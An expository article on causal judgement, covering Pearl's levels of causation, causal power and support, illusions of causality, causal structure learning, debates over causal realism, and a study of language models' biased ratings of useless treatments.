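# Human causal judgement, causal realism and causal reasoning in machines

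## What a causal judgement is and what causal realism claims

A causal judgement is a judgement that one thing brings about, prevents or changes another, for example that smoking causes cancer or that a drought caused a famine. Psychologists study how people reach such judgements, and statisticians and computer scientists work out when data support them. Philosophers ask what in the world, if anything, makes them true.

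All of these fields use the example of the barometer. When atmospheric pressure falls, the needle drops and a storm often follows some hours later. Somebody who watches the needle can forecast the weather fairly well, yet nobody thinks the needle causes the storm. The psychologists Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, use the case to distinguish people's knowledge that a reading helps to predict the weather from their knowledge that moving the needle by hand would not change the weather.

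### Strength, structure and the single case

Some causal questions are about strength, such as how much a fall in air pressure raises the chance of a storm, and their answers are a matter of degree. Others are about structure, or what causes what, such as whether a barometer's needle affects the weather, the weather affects the needle, or some third thing affects both.

Causal structure and causal strength are easy to confuse because an estimate of strength usually assumes some structure. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, give the example of a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with holiday sales that might have happened anyway. The firm can calculate correctly and still get a precise estimate of an effect that does not exist.

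The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes claims about particular events, such as "the drought caused the famine", from general claims, such as "drowsy driving causes crashes". Knowing that a general claim is true does not settle what caused a particular event. Drowsy driving causes crashes, but a particular drowsy driver may have crashed because a tyre burst. Philosophers call the event that caused a particular outcome its actual cause.

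### Causal graphs, confounders and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from X to Y means that changing X can change Y directly. The graph for the barometer has three variables, with one arrow from pressure to the reading and another from pressure to the storm. The absence of an arrow between the reading and the storm is also part of the theory, because it means that moving the needle does not change the weather.

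The direction of an arrow in a causal graph also affects what the graph predicts. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 11.1*, contrast a graph in which rain leads to mud with one in which mud leads to rain. Both fit the fact that rain and mud occur together, but hosing a dry field makes mud without making rain, which fits only the first graph. Causal graphs of this kind contain no loops. Where two things seem to cause each other, as poverty and sickness do, the modeller separates them by date, so that poverty this year leads to sickness next year, which leads to poverty the year after.

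A causal graph does not show how strong the causal relationships are. Two towns could have the same barometer graph even if low pressure brings a storm nine times in ten in one and one time in ten in the other.

A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. If someone suspects that a barometer's needle causes storms, the confounder is air pressure. Pearl (2018) notes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that confounding has long been the main obstacle to inferring causes from data, because an unnoticed confounder can make two things rise and fall together although neither affects the other.

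Intervening on a variable gets around a confounder. An intervention sets the variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Pearl writes this as do(X = x), or do(X) for short. For example, opening the barometer's case and pinning the needle at "low" is an intervention on the reading. On the graph, an intervention removes every arrow into the variable and leaves the others unchanged, which Pearl calls graph surgery. Pinning the needle removes the arrow from pressure to the reading but leaves the arrow from pressure to the storm.

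Plenty of deliberate actions fail to be interventions in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks up the atmospheric pressure and then freely chooses to set the dial to match. The reading will go on predicting storms, because the confounder now works through the experimenter. In another case a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover because they expect to. The doctor did change whether they took the drug, but the act of giving it also reached their recovery by a second route. A proper intervention on X therefore has to meet several conditions:

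- It fixes X completely.
- It affects Y only by way of X.
- It shares no cause with Y.
- It leaves Y's other causes alone.

Researchers usually approximate this by assigning people to groups at random. Sometimes random assignment happens without a researcher, as when a draft lottery decided which young Americans served in the military. Ambuehl and colleagues describe how that lottery broke the link between service and its usual causes, such as family background, so economists could estimate how service itself affected people.

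### Why seeing a low reading differs from making one

Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose that pressure is low on 300 of 1,000 days, and that a storm follows on 60% of those days and on 10% of the rest. The barometer reads low on 90% of the low-pressure days and on 10% of the others.

An observer who only watches will then see 340 low readings, 270 on days when pressure really is low and 70 on other days. Storms follow 162 of the first group and 7 of the second, so P(storm | low reading), the probability of a storm given that one sees a low reading, is 169/340, or about 0.50. After a high reading the probability is only about 0.12, so the instrument is useful for predicting storms.

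Now suppose that somebody pins the needle at "low" on all 1,000 days. Pressure is still low on 300 of them, and storms follow on 180 of those days and on 70 of the remaining 700. That makes 250 storms, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is 0.25, the overall frequency of storms. Pinning the needle at "high" would give the same figure, so the reading has no effect on storms, even though it gives a good deal of information about them when the needle is not pinned.

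Written out, the two calculations differ in one place only:

P(storm | low reading) = 0.6 × 0.79 + 0.1 × 0.21 ≈ 0.50

P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.25

Both lines use the same storm rates, 0.6 and 0.1, but weight them differently. Observing a low reading raises the probability that pressure is low from 0.30 to 0.79, whereas forcing the reading low leaves it at 0.30, because the reading is then no longer evidence about the pressure. In general, if Z is the only confounder of X and Y and has been recorded, one finds the effect of do(X) by working out how Y depends on X within each value of Z, then averaging the results according to how common each value is in the whole population. Pearl gives this as the textbook case in which observation alone can answer a question about action. It works only because the graph is already known, and the records of readings and storms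 would not by themselves have supplied it.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. The first is association, or seeing, which covers questions such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. The second is intervention, or doing, which covers questions such as whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin. The third and highest is counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened had something been different. If I took an aspirin and my headache went, a counterfactual question is whether it would have gone anyway.

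All three can be asked of the barometer, and with the figures above they have three different answers.

| Level | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The needle is low. Will there be a storm? | about 0.50 |
| Intervention | I pin the needle at "low". Will there be a storm? | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual | The needle was low and a storm came. Would it have come if I had pinned the needle at "high"? | 1 |

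The last answer differs from the one above it because it concerns one particular day, on which everything needed for a storm was present. The needle's position was not one of those conditions, so the storm would still have come if the needle had been in a different position. When the needle is pinned at "high" on a day picked at random, a storm follows only a quarter of the time. Pearl's notation for the counterfactual level is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′.

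Courts ask counterfactual questions when they want to know whether an injury would have happened but for what the defendant did. These questions are harder to settle than those at the other levels, because nobody can give a patient a drug, note the result, and then run the same day again without it. A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those at the levels below. However, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that data from a lower level almost never determine the answers at a higher one.

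### The two claims within causal realism

Goddu and Gopnik (2024), in *The development of human causal learning and reasoning*, argue that adults think of causal relations as objective. For example, an adult whose front door will not open tries another key or jiggles the knob. They take this to rest on an assumption that the lock has to be a particular way for the door to open, whatever the person does. This is a finding about how people think, and everyone could be mistaken.

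Causal realism is the view that causal relations hold independently of what anyone thinks, wants or can do. Realists therefore deny that causal relations are projections of human habits of thought, or that they depend on language or practical interests. On this view, the moon caused tides before anyone existed to notice them, and it causes them now even though nobody can move the moon. Realism is compatible with mental causes. A rumour may start a run on a bank by frightening people, but whether it did so does not depend on what anyone later judges.

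Many realists claim more than mind-independence. In *Causal Realism*, Chakravartty (2005) adds that some kind of necessity ties a cause to its effect, so that there is more to causation than events of one sort following events of another regularly or with a certain probability. This further claim is called non-Humean, after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, whom most readers take to have denied it. Humeans hold that causal facts reduce to patterns of events, so that everything that ever happens fixes all the causal facts. Non-Humeans think there is something further. When a struck match lights, for example, this might be a power in the match or a necessary connection between the striking and the flame.

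One can accept mind-independence and reject the non-Humean addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) explains that, on the standard reading of Hume, regularities would exist even if there were no minds, and only the feeling of necessity comes from us. If causation consists in such regularities, it is mind-independent too. Jovanović and Lazarević (2025), in *How Causal Realism Survived Russell's Attack*, call this position modest causal realism and compare it with the history of heat. Physicists gave up the idea that heat was a special fluid and came to explain it by the motion of particles, but nobody concluded that temperature was unreal. Jovanović and Lazarević count David Lewis, the best-known Humean of the last century, as a modest causal realist. Chakravartty's definition would exclude him, so people who call themselves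 causal realists may mean either of the two claims.

Both positions have difficulties. A Humean has to say which patterns are causal, since low barometer readings regularly come before storms without causing them. The usual answer is that a causal pattern must follow from the laws of nature, and that the laws are the generalisations that best balance simplicity and information in summarising the world's events. But simplicity and the right balance seem to be partly human standards. If they are, the patterns exist without us but which of them are causal depends partly on us, and the modest realist loses some of the mind-independence that was the point of the position. The non-Humean avoids this problem but has to posit a necessity that, as Chakravartty concedes, nobody could detect even in principle.

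Causal graphs do not settle whether causal realism is true. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that researchers usually assume the mechanisms exist whether or not anyone can discover them. This is the claim of mind-independence, adopted as a working assumption, and it leaves open whether a mechanism is anything more than a pattern. The idea of intervention does not make causation depend on people either. The conditions on an intervention are stated only in terms of causes and effects, so a process that involves no people can meet them.

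### Where machines come in

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers then train it further on worked examples and on scored attempts at tasks. Many current models can also run programs and receive the output.

It is not obvious where such a system belongs among Pearl's levels. In 2018 he placed the learning machines of the day at the level of association. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) keeps ordinary learning from data there, and puts programs that choose among actions and learn from the rewards at the level of intervention. Learning from text fits neither description neatly. The model did not gather the text by acting, but the text is full of reports by people who did act, their explanations of what happened and their guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

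A language model learns about causes largely from human causal judgements, including mistaken ones, and human judgement is also the most readily available standard for assessing it. Whether there is a better standard depends partly on whether causal realism is true. If causal relations hold regardless of what anyone thinks, a machine could agree with everyone and still be wrong. If they at least partly reflect the standpoint of beings who act and deliberate, we need to ask whether a machine could occupy that standpoint and what that would require. What do human causal judgement and the dispute over realism tell us about what a machine would need in order to represent causes, and about how we could tell whether it does?

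## Judging how strong a cause is from frequencies

People often judge how strong a cause is from a record of when the cause was present and when the effect followed. Someone who takes a new medicine on some nights and not on others, for instance, may compare how often she sleeps well on each kind of night. Psychologists study this ability with made-up records. In one experiment, students played microbiologists who wanted to know whether certain rays make viruses mutate. One set of records came to this:

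| | Viruses mutated | Viruses did not mutate |
|---|---|---|
| Dish exposed to rays | 6 | 2 |
| Dish not exposed | 4 | 4 |

The simplest measure of the rays' strength is the contingency, written ΔP, which is how much more often the effect occurs with the candidate cause than without it:

ΔP = P(e|c) − P(e|not c)

P(e|not c) is the base rate, or how often the effect e occurs when the candidate cause c is absent. The viruses mutated in 6 of the 8 exposed dishes and 4 of the 8 others, so ΔP is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. A positive ΔP suggests that the candidate produces the effect, and a negative one that it prevents the effect.

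If there is no confounder, ΔP is also the difference in the effect's frequency between exposing every dish and exposing none. That makes it the right number for many decisions. As Ambuehl and colleagues point out, someone deciding whether to pay for a treatment needs to know how much it raises the chance of recovery. But ΔP also depends on how often the effect would happen without the cause, so it is a less obvious measure of the cause's strength.

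### Causal power

Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, proposed a measure that separates the two. Causal power is the estimated probability that a cause, acting alone, would produce its effect. In the records above, half of the unexposed dishes mutated, so about 4 of the 8 exposed ones would presumably have mutated without the rays. The rays could make a difference only to the other 4. Two of those mutated, which gives a power of 2/4, or 0.5. The general formula is:

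power = ΔP / (1 − P(e|not c))

Three sets of records with the same ΔP can therefore have very different powers.

| Exposed dishes that mutated | Unexposed dishes that mutated | ΔP | Causal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

In the last row the rays had only two dishes left to work on, and both mutated.

The formula follows from the noisy-OR rule, in which each cause present has its own independent chance of producing the effect. Suppose the background causes together produce the effect with probability w₀ and the candidate produces it with probability w₁. When the candidate is present, the effect is absent only if neither the background causes nor the candidate produces it, which has probability (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁). So P(e|c) is w₀ + w₁ − w₀w₁, while P(e|not c) is w₀. Subtracting the second from the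 first gives ΔP = w₁(1 − w₀), and dividing by 1 − w₀ leaves w₁, the causal power.

The derivation requires the background causes to be equally common with and without the candidate, so that nothing confounds the comparison. The candidate and the background causes must also act independently. A dropped cigarette and a dry forest don't meet this condition, because the cigarette needs the dryness to start a fire. The reasoner does not have to know what the background causes are, only that these conditions hold.

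When the assumptions behind causal power hold, power, unlike ΔP, carries over to situations with a different base rate. Rays with a power of 0.5 would raise the mutation rate from 0 to 50% in a virus that never mutates on its own, but only from 80% to 90% in a virus that already mutates 80% of the time.

For a cause that prevents its effect, the comparison runs the other way, because a preventive cause can act only on cases where the effect would have occurred:

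preventive power = −ΔP / P(e|not c)

Suppose all 8 people in a control group have headaches, and 6 of 8 people who took a drug do. ΔP is −0.25, and the drug has stopped 2 of 8 headaches, so its power is 0.25. If instead 4 of the 8 people in the control group and 2 of the 8 who took the drug have headaches, ΔP is still −0.25, but the drug has stopped 2 of 4 headaches, so its power is 0.5.

Power is undefined when the effect always occurs even without the cause, because the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Cheng describes an allergy test in which a doctor scratched her back in many places and put a sample of a different food on each scratch. Hives broke out at every spot. It turned out that Cheng was allergic to scratches. ΔP was 0 for every food, but nobody could conclude that the foods were harmless, because hives would have appeared at every spot without them. Power is also undefined when a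 headache drug is tested on people who have no headaches, because the drug has no headaches to relieve. ΔP is 0 in both cases, and on this point power is closer to common sense. Cheng also cites experiments in which people who were able to say they were uncertain did so when the effect always occurred.

### What people's ratings follow

Buehner, Cheng and Clifford (2003), in *From Covariation to Causation*, ran the experiment with the rays. Their 52 students each saw 15 sets of 16 dishes, one dish at a time, and after each set rated how strongly the rays caused mutation, from 0 to 100. The three sets in the table above have the same ΔP, but their mean ratings were 34, 47 and 58, rising with power, though much less steeply. In a parallel experiment with vaccines, ratings instead fell as the base rate of disease rose, as the preventive formula predicts. With ΔP fixed at −0.25, the mean rating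 fell from 72 at a base rate of 25% to 21 at a base rate of 100%.

The opposite slopes also count against the idea that causal judgement is a by-product of association, as when a dog comes to expect food at the sound of a bell. In Rescorla and Wagner's standard model of such learning, each trial shifts the learner's expectation by a fraction of the gap between it and what happened. With a single candidate cause, the expectation settles at ΔP, whatever the base rate, if the learner adjusts equally fast whether or not the effect occurs. If the learner adjusts at different speeds in the two cases, the base rate matters, but it pushes ratings of producing and preventing causes in the same direction.

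Other ratings did not fit power either. Four of the sets had a power of 1, and their mean ratings fell from 89 to 58 as ΔP fell from 1 to 0.25. The students also gave positive ratings to rays that did nothing. When 6 of 8 dishes mutated with the rays and 6 of 8 without them, the mean rating was 43.

Buehner and colleagues suspected that the question was ambiguous. "How strongly do the rays cause mutation?" might mean how much difference the rays make among these dishes (ΔP) or how often they would cause mutation where nothing else does (power). When they sorted the students into two groups by their answers, the ratings of 33 students mostly followed power and those of 19 mostly followed ΔP.

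They then ran a second experiment, with 51 students and a clearer question, on medicines that might cause or prevent headaches. The students saw all 72 patients in a trial on one screen and learned that the patients had been randomly assigned to their groups. Students who thought a medicine caused headaches estimated how many of 100 people without a headache would get one if they took it. For three medicines with a ΔP of 0.5 and powers of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the median answers were 50, 75 and 100. For the two useless medicines, 47 of the 50 students who judged both said that neither had any effect.

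That matches power exactly, but the new question is close to the definition of power. The experiment shows that people can work out this quantity from frequencies when asked for it clearly. It is weaker evidence that they ordinarily have power in mind when they call a cause strong.

### Causal support

People who rate a cause's strength may also be partly answering a different question, namely whether there is a causal link at all. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, turned this idea into a measure called causal support. It compares two causal graphs. In Graph 0 only the background causes have an arrow to the effect, and in Graph 1 the candidate has an arrow to it as well. Support is the logarithm of how much more probable the data are under Graph 1:

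support = log [P(data | Graph 1) / P(data | Graph 0)]

The strengths of the arrows are unknown, so the calculation averages over all possible strengths. Suppose that all strengths between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, and that the effect occurs in 2 of 4 cases with the candidate and in 0 of 4 without it. These data are about 1.9 times as probable under Graph 1 as under Graph 0, which is hardly any evidence. If the effect occurs in 10 of 20 cases with the candidate and in 0 of 20 without it, the data are about 450 times as probable under Graph 1. ΔP and power are 0.5 for both sets of data, because they depend only on proportions.

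ΔP and causal power are both estimates of the strength of the candidate's arrow, assuming Graph 1. Griffiths and Tenenbaum showed that the two differ only in the rule for combining causes. If each cause adds a fixed amount to the probability of the effect, the strength that best fits the data is ΔP. If the causes combine by noisy-OR, the best-fitting strength is causal power, and a matching rule for prevention yields preventive power. Under the additive rule, a cause that adds 0.5 to a base rate of 0.75 would give a probability above 1. However, Griffiths and Tenenbaum do not think that noisy-OR is always right, since the appropriate rule depends on how the causes work.

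The evidence for a causal link can be strong even when the link is weak. Griffiths and Tenenbaum cite an estimate that smoking raises the probability of lung cancer by only 0.00083, yet smoking is a well-established cause of the disease.

Causal support also explains the odd ratings of rays that had no effect. When no dish mutates in either group, all eight irradiated dishes could have shown an effect and none did. If all strengths were equally likely beforehand, the data favour Graph 0 by 9 to 1. When 6 of 8 mutate in both groups, only about two irradiated dishes could have shown an effect, and the data favour Graph 0 by only about 1.4 to 1. When every dish mutates, the data barely discriminate between the graphs. The students' mean ratings in these three cases were 9, 43 and 41. These ratings make little sense as estimates of strength, which should be 0 in the first two cases, but they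 are reasonable as judgements of how far the records leave a causal link open.

Across all 15 sets of rays, the correlation with the mean ratings was 0.97 for support, 0.89 for ΔP and 0.88 for power. Support also did best on ratings that the psychologists Lober and Shanks had collected as evidence against power, with correlations of 0.99 for support, 0.98 for ΔP and 0.58 for power. ΔP was 0.4 in three of their conditions. The effect occurred in 30 of 30 cases with the cause and 18 of 30 without it in the first condition, in 24 and 12 in the second, and in 12 and 0 in the third. People gave the second condition the lowest rating. Neither ΔP nor power can produce this dip, because ΔP is the same in all three conditions and power falls steadily from the first to the third. Support is higher in the third condition than in the second because 12 against 0 is harder to get by chance than 24 against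 12.

The assumption that all strengths are equally likely beforehand is convenient rather than realistic. Lu et al. (2008) proposed that people approach a new problem expecting causes to be few and strong. A model with these expectations fitted people's judgements of both how strong a cause is and whether a causal link exists. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a later experiment, by Yeung and Griffiths, that measured prior expectations more directly. Each answer determined the next set of data, so that over many rounds the answers drifted towards what people believed at the start. Participants expected a cause to produce its effect almost every time. The idea that causes are few implies that they should also have expected background causes to be weak when the candidate cause was strong, but they did not. So there is better evidence that people expect causes to be strong than that they expect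 them to be few.

### Illusions of causality

Psychologists call it an illusion of causality when people see a causal link in data that show no contingency. A typical experiment uses records like these:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | 80 | 20 |
| Did not take it | 16 | 4 |

Eighty per cent of the patients recovered in each group, so ΔP and power are both 0. Yet the average participant concludes that the medicine works. It is easy to notice that eighty people took it and got better, but seeing that it made no difference requires comparing them with the small group in the second row. If the same table instead shows a majority and a minority group in its rows and counts people who committed a crime in its second column, participants typically conclude that the minority is more criminal, though both groups have the same crime rate.

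The illusion of a causal link is strongest when both the supposed cause and the outcome are common. In *Thinking fast and biased*, by Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute, 200 people played doctors and decided whether to give a drug to each of 30 patients, 80% of whom were programmed to recover either way. In tasks like this, people who give the drug more often tend to rate it as more effective. Some participants gave it to every patient, so they never saw what happened without it. A second experiment fixed how many treated and untreated patients each person saw. In that experiment, people who prefer to rely on intuition showed a stronger illusion, a link that the first experiment had not found.

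People also underestimate real effects. Ambuehl and colleagues report an experiment in which participants had to state probabilities rather than give ratings, and many perceived such effects as only a quarter of their true size.

### Are people being irrational?

One defence of people's answers uses Bayesian updating, in which a reasoner combines her prior beliefs with new data. Suppose that before seeing the table above, someone expects about half of all patients to recover, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen 5 of 10 recover in each group. She then estimates a recovery rate of 85 in 110, or 77%, for treated patients and 21 in 30, or 70%, for untreated ones. The estimates differ because data from 100 patients shift her further from her initial estimate than data from 20 do.

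Her arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the medicine. The gap shrinks as more records come in, and it disappears if she expected 80% to recover in the first place. The defence also depends on groups of unequal size, so it doesn't cover the students who gave useless rays a mean rating of 43, because they had seen 8 dishes of each kind. Buehner and colleagues suggested that those students had slightly misremembered the records. Their estimates of the two mutation rates for the useless rays differed by about 4 points on average, in favour of the rays.

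A second defence is that people assume hidden causes. Ambuehl and colleagues describe experiments by Ng and others in which participants spontaneously supposed that the untreated patients had stronger immune systems or milder illnesses. If so, equal recovery rates are evidence that the medicine works. For example, if only 60% of the treated patients would have recovered without the medicine, it raised their recovery rate from 60% to 80%, which is a causal power of 0.5. The supposition is sensible because, outside the laboratory, people who take medicine are often sicker than people who don't.

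But participants seem to have assumed the hidden difference because they already believed that the medicine worked, and then used it to protect that belief. Random assignment should also rule out such a difference. In the second experiment by Buehner and colleagues, where the students knew that the assignment was random, the illusion almost vanished. This fits the hidden-cause account but doesn't settle the matter, because the students were also asked a clearer question and saw all the patients at once.

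The illusion does not seem to depend on the fast pace of laboratory tasks. *Causal learning with two confounded causes over weeks* (Rottman, 2025) summarises an earlier study in which participants saw one piece of evidence a day and still came to believe in relations that were not there. In another study, the effect came up to 21 hours after the cause. Longer delays may have slowed learning a little, but after 16 days people had learned about equally well at every delay.

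Rottman's new experiments used a smartphone app to present evidence about two possible causes once a day for 24 days. The two causes tended to occur together, so participants had to allow for one to judge the other. One way is to calculate ΔP for the first cause using only the days when the second was absent. Participants partly allowed for the other cause, but not enough, and they also did so imperfectly in the fast version of the task. They also underrated a weak cause when it appeared alongside a strong one.

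### The same task for language models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three language models a version of the medical task. They generated 1,000 scenarios, each listing between 20 and 100 patients and stating whether each patient took a treatment and whether the patient recovered. In every scenario, the recovery rate was the same with and without the treatment. The prompt asked the model to take the role of a doctor or medical researcher and rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted only 0 as correct.

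| Model | Mean rating | Share of answers that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce causal language without understanding causation. Their results show that the models' ratings were unreliable and would mislead a doctor who relied on them. It is harder to conclude that the models lack understanding, partly because Carro and colleagues did not give the task to people. The students who saw useless rays gave mean ratings as high as 43, and few people would say those students had no understanding of causation. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but the means for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are not obviously worse than the human ones. The mean for GPT-4o-mini is much higher.

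The scale is also a problem. The prompt labelled 0 as "non-effective", 50 as "quite effective" and 100 as "totally effective". In the experiment by Blanco and colleagues, 0 meant that the drug had no effect on recovery and 100 that it clearly promoted recovery. "Effective" could be read as meaning that most people who take the treatment get better, regardless of how many recover without it. The correct answer is also at the end of the scale, so any tendency to avoid extreme numbers would look like an illusion, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge.

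Zero was not always the most sensible rating. Some scenarios concerned established treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, and a few dozen records are not enough to conclude that paracetamol does nothing. But prior knowledge of the treatments cannot explain the overall result, because ratings were slightly higher for treatments with invented names or no name.

All the scenarios had zero contingency, so the experiment cannot show whether the models would have rated an effective treatment higher. GPT-4o-mini's mean rating was 76, but we can't tell whether it would distinguish effective treatments by rating them, say, 95 or would give every treatment 76.

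The three models date from 2024 and were told to reply with only a number. Newer models often work through a problem before answering, and many can run a program that compares two recovery rates in a few lines. The experiment is therefore little evidence of what current models can do when they have room to calculate. A more informative version would mix useless treatments with helpful and harmful ones and show people the same records. It would also replace the rating with the clearer question that Buehner and colleagues used, by asking how many of 100 patients who would otherwise stay ill would recover if they took the treatment.

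## Working out what causes what by watching and by acting

In the medical tasks, everyone knew that any causal link ran from treatment to recovery, because a recovery could not have caused the earlier treatment. Often, though, people have to work out what causes what, a process psychologists call structure learning. They can do this by watching how things vary together, or by changing something and seeing what else changes.

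### What watching leaves open

Imagine a panel with three lamps, A, B and C. An observer looks at it 100 times and notes which lamps are lit.

| A | B | C | Times seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 32 |
| on | on | off | 8 |
| on | off | on | 2 |
| on | off | off | 8 |
| off | on | on | 8 |
| off | on | off | 2 |
| off | off | on | 8 |
| off | off | off | 32 |

C is on in 34 of the 50 cases where A is on, and in only 16 of the 50 where A is off. But once we know the state of B, knowing A doesn't help predict C. When B is on, C is on 80% of the time, whether A is on (32 of 40) or off (8 of 10). Statisticians call A and C independent given B.

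One graph that fits these records is the chain A → B → C, in which A is on half the time, B matches A 80% of the time and C matches B 80% of the time. Under the Markov condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, the variable carries no further information about anything it does not cause. B is the only direct cause of C in this chain, so A and C are independent once we know B.

The common-cause graph A ← B → C fits equally well. If B is on half the time, and A and C each match it 80% of the time, the expected frequencies are exactly those in the table. The reversed chain A ← B ← C also gives the same frequencies. More observations would not help, because all three graphs predict the same results. Causal graphs that observation alone cannot distinguish are called Markov equivalent.

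In the common-effect graph A → B ← C, by contrast, A and C are independent until the observer looks at B. If B is on, they become dependent, because if A is off then C probably turned B on. A and C vary together in the records, which rules this graph out.

With only two variables, A → B and B → A are always Markov equivalent. An observer can find the direction by watching only if they assume something more, for example about how causes usually work. Even the conclusions about three lamps depend on the assumption that no hidden switch controls several of them.

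### What one intervention adds

Suppose that the observer now forces B on and looks at the other lamps. This cuts any arrow into B, so the four graphs make four different predictions. (In the common-effect graph, A and C are each on half the time.)

| Graph | A is on | C is on |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 50% | 80% |
| A ← B → C | 80% | 80% |
| A ← B ← C | 80% | 50% |
| A → B ← C | 50% | 50% |

A few dozen trials would probably settle the matter. Forcing A on would be less useful, because the observer could not tell the common cause from the reversed chain. It would change B and C if the chain were right, but neither of them under the other two structures.

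### Testing independencies and comparing graphs

There are two main models of how a learner could infer a graph from data. In the first, the learner checks which variables are independent, both overall and given the others, and keeps only the graphs that imply the same pattern. For the lamps, this would leave the two chains and the common cause. The method doesn't rank the remaining graphs, and it needs enough data for the tests to be reliable. It also assumes that no independence is an accident, such as one that arises when two routes from one variable to another cancel out.

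The second model is Bayesian. The learner starts with a probability for each graph and multiplies it by the probability of the data under that graph:

P(graph | data) ∝ P(data | graph) × P(graph)

Suppose a learner thinks the chain and the common effect equally likely. In the common-effect graph, A and C each turn B on with probability 0.8 by the noisy-OR rule, and nothing else turns B on. She sees A off and both B and C on. This has probability 0.08 under the chain and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20 under the common effect. This single observation raises her probability for the common effect from 0.5 to 0.20/0.28, or about 0.71.

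If she doesn't know the strengths of the arrows, she averages over the possible values, as causal support does. The averaging favours simple graphs, because a graph with more arrows has more possible combinations of strengths, and most of them fit any given data badly.

Bayesian learners can use prior beliefs to choose between Markov-equivalent causal structures, which observational data alone can't distinguish. Suppose that lamp A is never on without lamp B, while B is often on without A. Perhaps A always turns B on and something else sometimes does too, or perhaps B turns A on, but only some of the time. Someone who expects causes to be strong, as people seem to, will favour the first explanation.

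Some evidence suggests that people can do both kinds of learning. Ambuehl and colleagues report an experiment in which participants chose between proposed causal models of four variables and could look up correlations in the data. About three fifths consistently rejected models that the correlations contradicted, and tripling the payment did not change how well participants did. Testing independencies suited this task because participants had summary statistics available.

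People look more Bayesian when they see one case at a time. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that people infer causes from samples too small for any statistical test to give a significant result. People's prior beliefs also affect what they learn. In an experiment by Lucas and Griffiths, some participants first saw a machine that needed two objects together to activate it. When a new object failed to activate the machine alone, they largely ignored the failure, which is sensible because the object might have needed a partner.

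### How well adults do

Adults are often poor at learning causal structure from observation alone. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a study in which Lagnado and Sloman showed people 50 observations of a three-variable system and asked them to choose the right graph from five. The participants did no better than chance. In a study by White, people who read sentences about which species occurred together in a nature reserve also performed near chance.

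People are much better at working out what causes what when they can intervene. In an experiment by Coenen and others, participants who could freely set the variables picked the right three-variable graph from two options 87% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003) also found, in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, that people did better when they could intervene than when they could only observe.

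Interventions supply evidence that observation cannot, and they also give a clue about timing, because an action's effects come after it. Lagnado and Sloman later found that knowing the order of events improves structure learning. If light B always comes on just before light C, C is probably not the cause of B. The order of events can mislead, however, since a barometer's needle drops before a storm without causing it.

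In *Causal induction in time*, Gong (2023) studied how people learn causes from events as they unfold, as when someone with occasional itching tries to work out which new food or shower gel is responsible. People could tell whether one kind of event produced another, was produced by it, or both. They also recognised causes that prevent events. They were slightly less accurate than a program that considered every explanation, but they did much less calculation. When they chose interventions, they seemed to weigh how much they would learn from a test against how hard the result would be to interpret.

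Considering every possible graph soon becomes impractical, since three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281. Fernbach and Sloman found that people instead build a graph one link at a time. When they turn on A and see B and C come on, they tend to conclude that A directly causes both. If the real structure is A → B → C, they have added an arrow from A to C that isn't there. To find the mistake, they would have to turn A on while holding B off.

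Bramley and others proposed that a learner keeps a single graph in mind and revises a few of its arrows after each new piece of evidence, taking the rest as given. They named the model after the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared theorists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, one beam at a time. The model explains why people rarely jump from one graph to a very different one and why recent evidence influences them more than older evidence does.

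Other experiments suggest that people weigh several structures at once. In one, Acuña and Schrater had people choose among options whose rewards might or might not be linked, and people's behaviour changed smoothly as the evidence for a link grew. This may still be consistent with Bramley's model, because a person who holds one graph at a time, but switches between graphs roughly in proportion to their plausibility, would look on average like someone weighing them all. Effort also affects whether people weigh more than one model. Musolff and Zimmermann gave people two possible models of how an outcome came about. People who had to calculate each model's prediction themselves used only the more likely model, although they still acknowledged that the other might be right.

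### The blicket detector

In 2000, Gopnik and Sobel introduced a machine called the blicket detector to study how children learn causal structure. It lights up or plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Blickets look no different from other objects, so a child has to work out which ones are blickets from what the machine does. By the age of four, children do this correctly in simple cases.

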